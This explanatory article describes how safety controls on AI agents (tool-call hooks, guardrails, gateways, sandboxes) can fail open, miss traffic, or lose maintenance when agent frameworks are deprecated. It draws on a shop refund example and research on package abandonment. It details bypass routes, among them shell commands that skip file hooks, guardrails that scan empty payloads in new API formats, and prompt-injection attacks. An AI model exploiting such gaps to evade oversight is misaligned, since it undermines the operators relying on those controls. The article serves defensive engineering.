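# What happens to AI agent safety controls when the software framework beneath them is deprecated

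## Agent frameworks, safety controls and what deprecation means

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions as well as words. Developers usually build one on an agent framework, a software library or server that runs the loop in which the model chooses tools, calls them and reads the results. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 100 open-source frameworks have appeared on GitHub, and that incompatibilities after version updates affect over 23% of agent projects. Many of these incompatibilities break the build, so the developer notices them at once.

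A safety control is code or configuration that blocks, limits, reviews or records what an agent does. Many controls work only through the interfaces of one framework. If the maintainers freeze, replace or abandon that framework, a control can lose its upkeep, behave differently or stop running. This can be hard to notice because the agent carries on as before. The outcome depends on where the developer attached the control and what the maintainers did to the framework.

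### One request through the loop

Suppose an online shop has a customer-service agent with one tool for looking up orders and another, `issue_refund`, for sending money back. The shop wants a person to approve any refund above $500. A customer writes that a $620 coffee machine arrived broken.

The framework sends the model the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each tool, the conversation so far and the new message. The model replies with a structured request to look up the order, which it cannot do itself. The framework reads the request, runs the lookup function, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. This time the model requests `issue_refund` with an amount of 620. The framework runs that function too, which sends the customer the money. On the next call the model writes an apology to the customer and requests no tool, which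 ends the loop.

Anthropic documents the same cycle for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents on its Claude models. The loop goes from one turn to the next without handing control back to the developer's own program. The developer can therefore step in between the request for a refund and the refund itself only if the framework provides a place to do so, called an attachment point. If a control there blocks the call, Claude receives a rejection message instead of the result, and typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

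### Five places to attach a control

The simplest place for a safety control is the system prompt, where the developer adds a sentence such as "Never refund more than $500 without approval." The framework only has to provide a parameter that carries the text, though even that can change. LangChain, one of the most widely used frameworks, renamed the parameter from `prompt` to `system_prompt` in version 1. The sentence receives no data and cannot block an action, so it works only as far as the model follows it. Specific instructions from early in a long session can also be lost, because Anthropic's SDK replaces older messages with a summary when the conversation nears the model's size limit. Anthropic therefore advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the SDK adds to every request.

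A hook around the model call is a function that the developer writes and the framework runs just before or after each call to the model. LangChain's *Custom middleware* lists `before_model`, `after_model` and `wrap_model_call`. These hooks receive the message history and can alter it, skip the model call or end the run. Developers often use them to run guardrails, which are checks on text entering or leaving a model, often made by a second model. In the shop, a guardrail could remove a card number from the customer's message or read the proposed refund before the tool runs. Guardrails are weaker at judging the action itself. *AgentTrust* (2026) points out that general-purpose classifiers such as Llama Guard respond to the surrounding text and ignore whether an action is irreversible.

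Controls also vary in which agents they cover. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that input guardrails in its Agents SDK run only for the first agent in a chain. If the shop has a reception agent that hands refund cases to a specialist, an input guardrail on the specialist does not run for those cases. Some agents have no place for a model-call hook. Microsoft's *Agent pipeline architecture* gives the example of an agent that sends its requests through GitHub Copilot, where the framework never calls the model directly and so has no call to wrap.

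A hook around the tool call fits the refund rule best, because it receives the tool's name (`issue_refund`) and exact arguments (620). It can allow the call, refuse it, change the amount or pause. Pausing allows for a human approval step, in which the agent waits until a person accepts, edits or rejects the proposed action. In OpenAI's SDK, the developer sets `needsApproval` on the tool, and the run then records an interruption instead of executing the call. LangChain lets the developer add a condition on the arguments, so that only refunds above the limit wait for a reviewer. It also needs somewhere to store the agent's state, since the reviewer may not answer for hours.

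Each framework names this hook differently. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists `PreToolUse` in Claude Code, `beforeShellExecution` in Cursor, a `@before_tool_call` decorator in CrewAI and an `on_tool_start` callback in LangChain. LangChain's current middleware guide offers `wrap_tool_call` instead. Controls also do not always run where their purpose would suggest. LangChain's approval step runs by default in the hook after the model call. A newer mode moves it inside the tool call, and LangChain plans to make that mode the default in its next major release. The point where a control attaches can therefore change even in a framework that has not been deprecated.

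Tool-call hooks still apply when an attacker has manipulated the model. An attacker may plant instructions in a web page or message that the agent reads (prompt injection) and persuade the model to request a refund, but the request still has to pass the hook. However, a hook can only check calls that reach it. In Anthropic's example, a hook that protects a file from the Write and Edit tools does not run if Claude changes the same file with a shell command. The shop would have the same gap if its agent also had a general tool for calling the payment company.

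A control fails closed if the action is blocked when the control is missing or broken, and fails open if the action proceeds. In Anthropic's SDK, a `PreToolUse` hook that crashes does not block the call by default. The call goes on to the ordinary permission rules, which may or may not stop it. Developers with a recent enough version can set the hook to block the call on failure. A hook that times out blocks the call even without that setting.

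Some frameworks run the whole loop on a server, so the server is the fourth attachment point. OGX's *OpenAI API Compatibility* describes a server that takes one request from the application, then calls the model, executes tools and feeds the results back. OGX was formerly Llama Stack, which called its guardrails "shields". A control on the server can cover every application that uses the server and can receive whatever passes through the loop. But hooks in the application's own code can't attach to a tool call that the server executes, so the developer depends on the controls the server offers and the settings that switch them on. In OGX's *Responses API vs Agents API*, guardrails require both a flag on the request and a moderation service that the operator has configured. A moderation service classifies text, so the $500 limit would need another mechanism.

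The last place for a control is outside the framework, in a gateway or a sandbox. A gateway stands between the agent and its tools and checks each call against a policy. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, which describes a product that AWS sells, uses a refund agent much like the shop's as its example. The gateway receives the tool's name, its arguments and the user's identity, which comes from a login token that the model cannot alter. It refuses any call that no policy permits, but it covers only calls routed through it.

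A sandbox confines the agent's process at the operating-system level, so it catches actions that tool-call hooks miss. *ActPlane* (2026), one such system, resolved 2.0 to 3.2 times as many policy violations as the alternatives tested, which included prompt and tool-call filters. But a sandbox has less information about what an action means, because the operating system handles files, processes and connections. At that level, a $620 refund looks much like a $20 one.

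Controls outside the framework depend on it least, but they usually still need something from it. *Sapien* (2026) presents a policy engine that works with any framework, but the framework must still call the engine when a request arrives, before each tool call, and after each permitted call returns. The code that connects them can also fail. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes how a policy applied at several places can fail because the code at one of them translates the action into a different question, forwards a call that the policy denied, or records nothing.

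### Controls in code and the model's trained behaviour

A model may also decline a dubious refund because its developers trained it to be careful. That disposition is part of the model and moves with it to any framework, whereas a hook stays in the code that calls it.

*NOMOS* (2026) lets us measure the two separately. It compiles a written policy into a gate that checks tool calls, and it tests the same gate with different models. On a set of banking tasks with planted attacks and no gate, the attacks succeeded 46.5% of the time against a 26-billion-parameter gemma model and 44.1% of the time against Llama-3.3-70B. With the gate in place, the models still issued the attacker's call in 42.4% and 40.7% of cases, but the gate blocked every one. On airline tasks without a gate, gemma broke the policy in 66.3% of the actions that changed data and Llama in 86.9%. The same ten coded rules reduced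 both rates to a similar low level. The gate also reduced the share of legitimate banking tasks completed, by 8.3 percentage points for gemma and 2.1 points for Llama.

These numbers support the case for enforcing rules in code, and they also show how a lost control might go unnoticed. More than half of the banking attacks failed even without the gate. Suppose an upgrade disconnected the gate and a developer then tried three attacks to check it. If the attempts were independent, all three would fail about one time in six, and the developer would conclude that the gate still worked.

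### How a framework ends

People use "deprecated" loosely for any software being phased out. The software's exact status matters to whoever maintains a safety control, because it determines whether the old code still gets fixes and can still run.

Strictly speaking, deprecation is a maintainer's notice that users should stop using an interface or package and that it may later be removed. A thriving framework can still deprecate individual features. LangChain promises that features it deprecates during the 1.x series will keep working, with security updates, at least until version 2.0. When it moved to 1.0, LangChain turned its older model hooks into middleware, moved much of its legacy code into a separate package called `langchain-classic`, and deleted the interfaces already marked for removal.

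In maintenance mode, a whole project stops gaining features but still gets some repairs, and how many depends on the maintainer. LangChain promises security patches and critical bug fixes, which its version 0.3 will get only until December 2026. According to VentureBeat, Microsoft promised "bug fixes, security patches and stability updates" for AutoGen and Semantic Kernel while steering customers away from both frameworks. An existing control should keep running under either promise, but it is less likely to gain a hook for a new type of tool.

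A project is abandoned when its maintenance ends, whether or not anyone announces it. Without an announcement, outsiders have to infer abandonment from the maintainers' silence. PyPI, the public index from which most Python developers install packages, applies a strict test to decide when someone else may take over a package name. Under its *Name Retention* policy, a project counts as abandoned rather than active only if its owner cannot be reached, it has had no release for twelve months, and the owner shows no activity on the project's home page.

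Status labels give only limited help. PyPI (2025) began to publish a machine-readable status for each project: active, archived or quarantined. Active is the default, so a package whose only maintainer left two years ago can carry the same label as one that had a release yesterday. The *Project Status Markers* specification in the Python Packaging User Guide also defines a "deprecated" status, but PyPI's first version left it out. Installation tools may warn users about an archived project but don't have to, and the package stays available for download.

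A successor is a different framework that the maintainers recommend in place of the old one. When OpenAI released its Agents SDK, Willison noted in *OpenAI Agents SDK* that it replaced the company's earlier Swarm project. Microsoft Agent Framework likewise succeeds AutoGen. Users of a control then have to port it, because the successor's hooks may have different names, receive different data or run at different times.

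Maintainers may remove features when they rename a framework, though a rename sounds milder because the same people keep working on the same code. When Llama Stack became OGX, the project also dropped several of its own interfaces. OGX's documentation is inconsistent about which ones were removed. Its account of version 1 lists the old Agents API among the removals, while its comparison page describes that API as functional but not recommended.

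A fork is a copy of the code that other people develop separately. Forking does not change the original, so a safety control gets the fork's repairs only after the control's owner switches to the fork. PyPI will sometimes transfer an abandoned package's name to a fork's maintainer if the maintainer has tried to reach the package's owner, has improved the code and can explain why a new name would not be suitable. Users of that name then receive updates from people they did not originally choose to trust.

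A framework can pass through several of these states. Its maintainers may name a successor, keep the old version in maintenance mode for a year, and then fall silent while a fork appears.

### What can happen to the control

For the control itself there are four outcomes, and there appears to be no study of how often each occurs.

The shop may stay on the old framework, whose code is now frozen. The refund hook still catches the $620 request, but no one fixes the code around it any more. This is one form of orphaned control, which is a safety control whose framework or attachment point no longer exists or no longer has a maintainer.

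A team may move a safety control to another framework, where it behaves differently. A hook that used to fail closed may now fail open, or cover only some of the tools. Arcjet's *Agent framework security*, a vendor's comparison of six frameworks, warns that copying old helper code into a new project can leave a team with a check that never runs.

The framework's maintainers may also remove the control or the attachment point it depends on. The program may then fail to start, which is better than a silent no-op, where the framework still accepts a setting but ignores it.

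Finally, the shop may rebuild the control elsewhere, for instance by turning its $500 rule into a gateway policy. Rewriting a rule can change it. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* starts with a requirement that refunds be limited to "$500 or less", but the policy meant to enforce it uses the condition `amount < 500`, so the gateway would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

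## How often open-source projects are abandoned and what their users do

Researchers have spent years counting abandoned software, but their counts cover ordinary packages, not safety controls. The results give a rough idea of how often a framework's maintenance might end and how quickly developers who build on it would respond. Agent frameworks are too young to have a comparable record, since LangChain, one of the earliest, appeared only in late 2022.

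### How often maintainers leave

Many open-source projects depend on one or two people. *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues, 2019) measures this with the "truck factor", the smallest number of developers whose departure would put a project in serious trouble. Its algorithm looks for the developers who mainly wrote at least half of a project's files. The study took the 500 most-starred GitHub repositories in each of six programming languages and removed those with short or incomplete histories, leaving 1,932. The truck factor was one in 57% of them.

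They counted a project as abandoned when all of these core developers had left. A developer had left if their last commit (a recorded change to the code) was at least a year older than the project's newest. By this measure, 315 projects (16%) were abandoned. New core developers later took over 128 of the 315 (41%), usually within a year, and in most cases only one person did so. Minor contributors went on to make a median of 126 commits to the other 187 projects, so a user who glanced at the recent activity could easily have missed that the core developers had left.

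Of the 32 people who told Avelino and colleagues why they had taken over an abandoned project, 17 said they were using the software themselves. Lack of time was the most common barrier, followed by difficulty getting permission to change the original repository. According to *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die*, formally claiming an abandoned package's name routinely takes longer than forking the code and renaming it. Nobody appears to have counted how often organised volunteer groups adopt abandoned packages.

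Similar figures come from npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. *Understanding the Response to Open-Source Dependency Abandonment in the npm Ecosystem* (Miller, Jahanshahi and colleagues, 2025) examined 28,100 packages that had reached at least 10,000 downloads in some month between 2015 and 2020. It counted a package as abandoned if its maintainers had said so, for instance by archiving the repository, or if at least two years of regular activity were followed by two years of none. Maintainers abandoned 4,108 of the packages (15%) during those six years. The abandoned packages had about as many downloads and stars as the others, so choosing a popular package offered little protection.

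A looser definition of abandonment gives a much higher figure. In *Understanding Abandonment and Slowdown Dynamics in the Maven Ecosystem*, Hasan, Yasmin and colleagues (2025) studied 403,048 libraries in the main registry for Java and found that 206,768 of them, or 51%, had no release in the last two years. Roughly a quarter of the libraries created between 2015 and 2021 stopped within their first year. The total includes obscure libraries and some that may be finished. Still, few libraries resume releases after such a long gap, since only 6.6% had ever gone more than two years between releases.

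For a widely used framework, the 15% or 16% figure is a better starting point than the 51%. Even the lower figures come mostly from projects without a large sponsor. Two developers surveyed by Avelino and colleagues thought the question hardly applied to them because a company backed their project.

### What users do about it

The npm researchers also studied projects that used abandoned packages. They randomly sampled 60,000 of about two million projects on GitHub and found 2,288 that had depended directly on a package when its maintainers abandoned it and that were still active afterwards. They followed these projects until September 2023 to see which removed the package. For comparison, they tracked how other projects responded to ordinary new releases and to security fixes.

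| Event | Projects that responded | Average time among those that did |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers abandon a package | 419 of 2,288 (18%) | 13.5 months |
| Maintainers publish an ordinary update | 1,366 of 7,916 (17%) | 10.5 months |
| Maintainers publish a security fix | 1,720 of 3,857 (44%) | 8.5 months |

The two rows on updates exclude projects whose settings would have installed the new version automatically. No such setting exists for abandonment, because someone has to choose a replacement and rewrite the code that used the old package. The 18% also makes users look somewhat more careless than they were, since some of the projects using an abandoned package stopped development themselves before they might have replaced it.

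Others may have had no pressing reason to act. Miller, Kästner and Vasilescu (2023), in *We Feel Like We're Winging It*, interviewed 33 developers who had depended on an abandoned package. A few had run into concrete problems, such as a core library that did not work with Python 3 when the team needed to upgrade. Most described lost time or possible future problems, and none had experienced a security vulnerability in an abandoned dependency. Many had made no preparations, and some of them preferred to wait until something broke. One developer objected that abandonment always creates work, because users must prepare for breakage or vulnerabilities even while the software works.

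The interviewees generally worried more about packages that run in the live product or handle security than about development tools. That is encouraging for safety controls if the team sees its agent framework as a security component. In the refund example, the developers might well see it only as the software that runs the chatbot.

*Designing Abandabot* (Miller, He and colleagues, 2026) reports on later interviews with 22 JavaScript maintainers about what makes one abandoned package matter more than another. The maintainers considered how deeply they had built the package into their code, whether good alternatives existed, how important its function was, and how soon changes elsewhere would force them to act. An agent framework is likely to be deeply integrated, since it runs the agent's whole loop.

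The researchers then built a classifier that uses a language model to predict which abandonments would matter to a given project, and compared its predictions with the judgments of 124 maintainers. They scored agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. The classifier scored 0.68 against the maintainers' unaided judgments and 0.84 after the maintainers had read its reasoning. The researchers treat the higher figure as an upper bound because people tend to agree with an answer they have been shown. Both scores measure agreement with maintainers' opinions, and the researchers did not check whether the abandonments later did any harm.

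### Whether an announcement helps

Users remove abandoned packages faster when maintainers announce the abandonment. After adjusting for differences such as a project's age, size and activity, Miller and colleagues' npm study found that users removed abandoned packages with an explicit notice at 1.58 times the rate of those without one (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). This is a correlation, and part of it may have another cause. For example, maintainers who post a notice may also be more likely to recommend a replacement. But a notice takes so little effort to write that even a modest effect would justify it.

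Few maintainers post a deprecation notice when they abandon a package. In *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem*, Zhong, He and colleagues (2024) identified 103,733 inactive packages on PyPI. They counted a package as inactive if it had no commits for a year and was overdue for a release, judging by how often it had put out releases before. They found only 9,173 packages with an explicit deprecation notice, counting an archived repository as a notice. The paper gives this as 1% of the inactive packages, but its counts allow for up to 9%.

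The researchers also surveyed 118 developers of inactive packages. About three-quarters did not intend to announce a deprecation. Lack of time was the most common obstacle, and 38% were unsure how to make an announcement. A second survey covered 106 developers whose own packages relied on a deprecated one. Two-thirds did not know about the deprecation at least six months after the notice. More than two-thirds rarely or never checked on their dependencies, although nearly 90% wanted to be notified of deprecations. Only about one in twenty people invited to each survey responded, so these percentages are rough.

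A notice is also less useful if it names no alternative, and only 8.7% of the notices named one. Python had no official way to mark a whole package as deprecated when Zhong and colleagues did their study. PyPI partly addressed this in 2025 by introducing status markers.

### When the newest version is an old one

Teams that do check their dependencies often look at technical lag, the gap between the version they have installed and the newest one available. This works badly for abandoned software, because once a user has installed the final release, the gap stays at zero and a dashboard will keep showing the package as up to date.

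Panter and Eisty (2026), in *MALTA*, propose a score from 0 to 100 that takes maintenance into account:

score = 100 × (0.55 × D + 0.35 × R + 0.10 × M)

D, for development activity, is the ratio of the rate of substantive commits over the latest 18 months to the rate over the 24 months before, capped at 1 and multiplied by e^(−t/180), where t is the number of days since the last such commit. R, for responsiveness to pull requests (changes that people propose to a project), is the share of recent requests that the maintainers accepted or closed, multiplied by one factor that shrinks as decisions take longer and another that shrinks as open requests grow older. Both reach zero at 180 days. M combines stars, forks, watchers and open issues, and drops by 70% if the maintainers have archived the repository.

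Suppose the online shop uses the newest version of an open-source guardrail library to remove card numbers from messages. The library's developers used to make ten commits a month, but over the last 18 months they averaged two a month, and the last one was 180 days ago. D is therefore 0.2 × e^(−1), or about 0.07. Ten people proposed changes during those 18 months. The maintainers decided on four after a median of 90 days, and the other six have been waiting for a median of 90 days, so R is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1. If M is 0.6, the score is about 14. Panter and Eisty call any score below 20 "effective abandonment", even though the shop's version check still shows no lag.

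Panter and Eisty applied the score to 11,047 Debian Linux packages whose source code is on GitHub. Of the 9,918 packages that looked low-risk by version lag, 6,167 (62%) scored below 40, which counts as high-risk. Of the 1,129 packages that were further behind, only 207 (18%) did. They explain that a large lag usually means the original developers are still publishing new versions, whereas an abandoned package looks current because no newer version will appear.

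However, the score does not distinguish a finished library from an abandoned one. If a small, stable library has had no commits and no pull requests for 18 months, D is zero, and the formula leaves out R and rescales the other weights. The library can then score at most about 15, however well it works. The reported average of 2,019 days since the last commit for the 6,167 packages also needs to be interpreted with care, because Panter and Eisty assigned a lag of ten years to every package for which they had no earlier commit history, more than a quarter of the dataset.

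Their best evidence comes from a test in which they calculated the score without using a repository's archived status. The score still rated 91% of the archived repositories as high-risk, against 55% of the others. Some of those others may be abandoned too, since many maintainers never archive their repositories. A team could reasonably use a low score to decide which packages to review, but would still have to review them.

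A project can also look healthy while getting little care. *Dumb Ways for an Open Source Project to Die* describes burned-out maintainers who merge typo fixes and routine updates for years but leave open anything that needs a design decision or debugging. MALTA might rate such a project well, because quick decisions on trivial pull requests raise R. The most important packages are probably not usually like this. *What About Our Bug*, which covers 30,340 bug reports across 500 of the most depended-upon npm packages, puts the median project's responsiveness at 70%.

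### Version problems in agent frameworks

Agent developers have trouble with versions. The figure of over 23% in the previous section comes from Wang and colleagues, who collected 8,710 discussion threads from 1,575 agent projects on GitHub, each with more than ten stars. They describe it as a share of projects, but they give other categories, such as tool failures (14%), as shares of the problems people reported, so it is unclear which the 23% measures. They also found that developers now commonly combine several frameworks in one agent, which makes the agent depend on the decisions of several groups of maintainers.

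*SelfHeal* (Islam, Raza and Wardat, 2026) examines how developers repair agents, using 930 bugs from Stack Overflow, GitHub and the Hugging Face forums and sorting the fixes into 23 patterns. One pattern, "Change Version", means switching to a different version of a library so that the parts work together again. Another, "Change Reference", often means correcting an import after the framework's maintainers have moved a module. Version changes made up at most 13.1% of the fixes on Stack Overflow, since that was the share of the most common pattern there, adding a missing step. The paper still describes version changes as frequent and attributes this to how quickly agent libraries develop. It compares this with the early years of neural-network software, for which an older study put version fixes at 17.6% on GitHub.

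Islam and colleagues count more than 65 new versions of LangChain in 2024 and more than 45 in 2025. LlamaIndex, another popular framework, had more than 140 in 2024 and more than 60 in 2025. Frequent releases are weak evidence that maintenance will last. In the Maven data, 21% of the abandoned libraries had averaged more than two releases a month while active, and most of those had lasted less than a year.

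Companies can also steer users away from an agent framework without abandoning it as these researchers define the term. Wang and colleagues chose ten representative frameworks, and the companies behind at least three of them (Swarm, AutoGen and Semantic Kernel) have already directed users to replacements. Ten frameworks are too few to estimate a rate. But as long as Microsoft keeps patching AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, they won't meet the npm study's threshold of two years without activity, so studies of abandonment probably understate how often agent developers have to decide whether to switch.

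Both agent studies draw on problems that somebody noticed and wrote about, and Islam and colleagues kept only the posts for which they could establish a solution. A broken import would easily end up in such a dataset, but if an upgrade silently disconnected the shop's refund hook, nobody would have a reason to post about it.

### From packages to safety controls

Maintainers abandon 15% of npm packages, and 82% of exposed projects never remove them, but multiplying these figures to get 12% doesn't give a valid estimate of how many safety controls end up on abandoned software. The 15% covers six years of JavaScript packages of every kind, and the 82% comes from a sample of projects that includes personal websites.

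More importantly, whether a shop removes a package is a separate matter from whether it keeps a control. The npm study would count a shop that replaced its old framework within a month as responding promptly, even if the shop lost its approval step in the move. It would count a shop that kept the old framework among the 82%, although that shop's approval step might keep catching $620 refunds for years. The studies are therefore much better evidence of how many controls lose their maintainers than of how many stop working.

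Companies that run agents with real money at stake may well handle abandoned packages better than the average repository. About half of the active projects in the npm sample had no stars, and the researchers could not observe closed-source software, which probably includes most such agents. Projects with more signs of governance, such as a licence, contribution guidelines and a code of conduct, were more likely to remove an abandoned package within two years. The odds of removal rose by 43% for each standard deviation on the researchers' governance score. Recent commits from corporate email addresses and automated dependency tools made no significant difference. A firm that enforces a rule against unsupported components would probably still act sooner than most.

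The outcome for safety controls could also be worse. In the survey by Zhong and colleagues, users of deprecated packages most often gave a vulnerability as their reason for acting, and 59% would act if a better alternative was available. Users of a control that has lost its maintainer may never have such a reason. One maintainer in the *Abandabot* interviews did not care whether a certain package was abandoned, because it had "literally no impact on the functionality of the app". Some felt the same about packages used for testing, though others considered those essential. Maintainers could misjudge a refund limit in the same way, because customers get the same service with or without it until someone requests a refund that a person should stop.

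An agent framework is harder to neglect than a typical small package. The *Abandabot* interviewees expected a simple utility to last for years without maintenance, but thought that a tool in a fast-changing environment would soon stop working with the software around it. An agent framework has to keep up with model providers' interfaces and new kinds of tools. Its users will probably notice within months that something no longer works, most likely a model they cannot call or a tool that returns errors. They will then have to upgrade or move, perhaps in a hurry, and will test for those failures afterwards because those are the ones they noticed.

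## Controls left on a framework that is no longer maintained

If the online shop stays on its old framework, nobody has to change the refund hook, and the framework will keep calling it before each `issue_refund`. But the hook can become less effective even if its own code stays the same. This can happen when researchers find security flaws in the framework, the model provider retires an interface, the shop starts sending messages in a new format, or a stranger gains the right to publish the package.

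### Who still fixes security flaws

A tool-call hook usually runs in the same process as the framework, so an attacker who exploits a flaw in the framework may get around even a sound hook. Gateways have the same problem. LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that forwards applications' requests to many model providers. The company's *Security Update*, by Dholakia and Jaffer, describes three serious flaws that were fixed in version 1.83.0. The worst let attackers bypass authentication, but only if the operator had turned on an optional login method. Exploiting the other two required a valid key. An installation frozen just before 1.83.0 still has all three. If it applies stricter guardrails to some users than to others, an intruder might escape the stricter ones by posing as another user.

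A team that stays on an old framework therefore needs to know who has promised to repair it. In October 2025, Microsoft announced that AutoGen and Semantic Kernel would merge into Microsoft Agent Framework. In Microsoft's *AutoGen Update*, the maintainer Eric Zhu wrote that AutoGen would "continue to receive critical bug fixes and security patches". VentureBeat also reported an assurance that "no breaking changes are planned". Zhu gave no end date and left Microsoft to decide which bugs were critical, but users could reasonably expect Microsoft to provide the fixes.

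A later notice is weaker. The README of Microsoft's *AutoGen*, rewritten after Agent Framework reached version 1.0, describes the project as "community managed going forward" and warns that responses may be limited. Contributors may submit bug fixes, security patches and better documentation, but the notice does not commit Microsoft or anyone else to write, review or release patches. It does not withdraw Zhu's promise either, so users can't tell whether that promise still holds. Some users may not see the notice at all, because it is missing from AutoGen's documentation site, as the software vendor Atlan points out.

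AutoGen's older design also survives in a fork called AG2 Classic, which is in maintenance mode too. In AG2's *Contributing*, the maintainers promise to fix security flaws and critical bugs and to keep the framework working on supported versions of Python, which is a firmer commitment than the one in the AutoGen README. The shop would have to switch to the fork to benefit.

Semantic Kernel has a clearer minimum support period. Shawn Henry, who leads the product team for all three frameworks, wrote that Microsoft would address critical bugs and security issues for at least one year after Agent Framework became generally available. Atlan dates that release to April 3, 2026, so the promise lasts until at least April 2027. When Agent Framework reached its last test version in February, however, Microsoft (2026) told Semantic Kernel users that "now is the time" to move.

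LangChain has announced that it will stop fixing version 0.3 in December 2026. The version was still receiving updates in May, when Yurtsev (2026) published *release(langchain): release 0.3.30*. Once maintenance ends, LangChain offers older versions "community support only", so no one in particular is committed to fixing flaws.

Teams that can't rewrite their old code can move to the `langchain-classic` package. According to LangChain (2026), it requires a recent version of `langchain-core`, the library underneath, so the old interfaces run on code that LangChain still develops, which is better for security. But a control moved to the package may never have been tested with that version of the core. LangChain's release policy also gives no separate end date for the package.

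### When the provider retires an interface

Even a well-patched framework stops working if it calls a service that no longer exists. OpenAI's Assistants API kept much of an agent on OpenAI's servers. An "assistant" object stored the choice of model, the instructions and the tool descriptions, and a "thread" stored the conversation. In 2025 OpenAI emailed developers that it would shut the API down on August 26, 2026, and add no features or models before then, according to a copy of the email in the forum post *Deprecation Notice*. OpenAI's *Assistants migration guide* confirms that the API shut down on that date.

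Microsoft's AutoGen releases included a component for the Assistants API, `OpenAIAssistantAgent`. In a frozen copy of AutoGen, the component's requests to that API now fail. This failure is fairly safe for refunds, because an agent that can't run can't send money without approval.

Developers can lose or alter a safety control when they rebuild the agent. There appears to be no published account of a team losing one in this migration, but the guide shows what teams had to move. Suppose the shop had put "Never refund more than $500 without approval" in its assistant's instructions. The guide suggests turning an assistant into a reusable prompt, another object stored by OpenAI. But in June 2026 OpenAI had already announced that it would shut down reusable prompts on November 30, and advised developers to move their contents into their own code. A shop that followed the guide in August would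 have had to move its refund rule twice in about three months, and could have lost or altered it each time.

According to the guide, the application's own code handles the tool loop under the new Responses API. The shop's developers must put the refund check into the loop they write, or choose a framework that provides a hook for it. If they only test whether the agent can look up orders and send refunds, they won't notice a missing check.

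Records can disappear too. The call that fetched messages from a thread no longer works, so a shop that used threads to log customer conversations needed to copy them before the shutdown. OpenWidget's *Our OpenAI Assistants Integration Is Going Away* (2026) tells customers of its website chat product that they will lose access to their assistant's chat history. OpenWidget decided not to support the replacement API and switched off its integration one day before OpenAI's deadline.

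A model's retirement may be harder to notice than the loss of a whole API. Suppose the shop's main agent uses a current model, while its guardrail uses GPT-4o mini to check each message for planted instructions. OpenAI plans to retire GPT-4o mini on January 14, 2027. After that, the guardrail's calls will fail but the agent's will succeed. If the guardrail fails open, customers will get the same service as before, but the guardrail will no longer check incoming messages.

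Replacing that guardrail could take longer than changing a model name. OpenAI will retire fine-tuned versions, which customers have trained on their own examples, together with the model they are based on. After January 6, 2027, even existing customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform. An organization with a fine-tuned guardrail would need to get similar results from a general model or train a classifier elsewhere. It may also have little time to do so. OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, but it announced the retirement of GPT-4o mini only three months ahead.

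### Traffic that the control does not inspect

A control can also keep running but receive nothing to check. This happened in LiteLLM with the Responses API, which OpenAI recommends in place of the Assistants API.

The older Chat Completions API takes an application's text in a list called `messages`. The Responses API takes it in a field called `input`, which may contain several kinds of item. A customer's words can appear in a part labelled `input_text`, and the result of a tool call in an item labelled `function_call_output`. A guardrail in the gateway needs code that finds the text in each format. LiteLLM's *Adding Guardrail Support to Endpoints* explains that developers have to add such code for every new type of request.

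LiteLLM introduced the Responses API as a beta in version 1.63.11 and added guardrail support in version 1.79.0, through a function meant to serve many request types. But eight guardrails relied on shared helper functions that could not read the new format: AIM, Lakera, Cato, Lasso, Repello, IBM, Azure Content Safety and LiteLLM's own secret detection for paying customers. LiteLLM's *v1.90.4*, a patch from July 2026, added support for the format to the helpers. According to LiteLLM's *v1.91.3*, the matching patch for the next version, the guardrails had been "scanning an empty payload" instead of the user's text and tool output.

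Suppose the shop had used one of these guardrails to remove card numbers, and it worked on Chat Completions. The developers then switched the agent to the Responses API without changing the guardrail's settings. When a customer typed a card number, the helper found no text, so the guardrail checked an empty string and the gateway passed the customer's message to the model with the card number still in it. A guardrail against prompt injection would have missed instructions hidden in an order note for the same reason, since the note reaches the model as a tool result.

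It is unclear when the gap began. In its notes, LiteLLM describes the patch as restoring coverage, which implies that an earlier version had it, but does not name that version. For Repello, the gap can't have existed before 1.90.0, because LiteLLM's *v1.90.0* lists that guardrail as new. For Lakera, it may have been a known limitation, since LiteLLM stated in its July 2026 documentation that the guardrail worked only with Chat Completions. LiteLLM has not published the number of affected users.

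The patch did not cover everything either. LiteLLM's *Lakera AI* describes a test on the much later version 1.110.3. The guardrail checked user messages sent through the Responses API, but when the developers put prohibited text only in the separate `instructions` field, the request still reached the model provider. The guardrail's check on outgoing text also skips model replies in the Responses format.

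Similar gaps have appeared elsewhere in LiteLLM. In June 2026, the contributor Anai-Guo (2026) reported in *fix(guardrails): scan Anthropic tool_result content blocks* that one family of guardrails silently skipped tool results in Anthropic's format. The code looked for a field named `text`, but Anthropic puts this text in `content`.

These gaps arose because LiteLLM gained new routes faster than its guardrails were updated to read them, not because it was abandoned. It was under active development throughout. Abandonment mainly affects what happens next. LiteLLM's maintainers released a patch, but anyone who stayed on version 1.90.3 would still have the gap. A gateway frozen before LiteLLM supported the Responses API would have no route for those requests. If developers using it sent the requests straight to OpenAI instead, they would bypass every guardrail in the gateway.

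### When the package changes hands

Most packages update through a public registry, and whoever controls a package's name there decides what its users receive next. The best-known takeover of a neglected package involved event-stream, a JavaScript library with around two million downloads a week. Its author, Dominic Tarr, no longer used it, and in 2018 he gave publishing rights to a volunteer who had offered to maintain it. The new maintainer added a dependency that later carried code for stealing bitcoin from users of a particular wallet. Other developers exposed the code that November.

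A takeover of an agent framework would be worse for a safety control than an ordinary flaw. The framework calls the refund hook, passes it arguments and enforces its result. A hostile publisher could change any of these steps without editing the shop's code. Guardrails and logging hooks also receive customers' messages, which the publisher could copy. A control that runs in a separate gateway is better protected, as long as the framework has no password or key for reaching the payment system directly.

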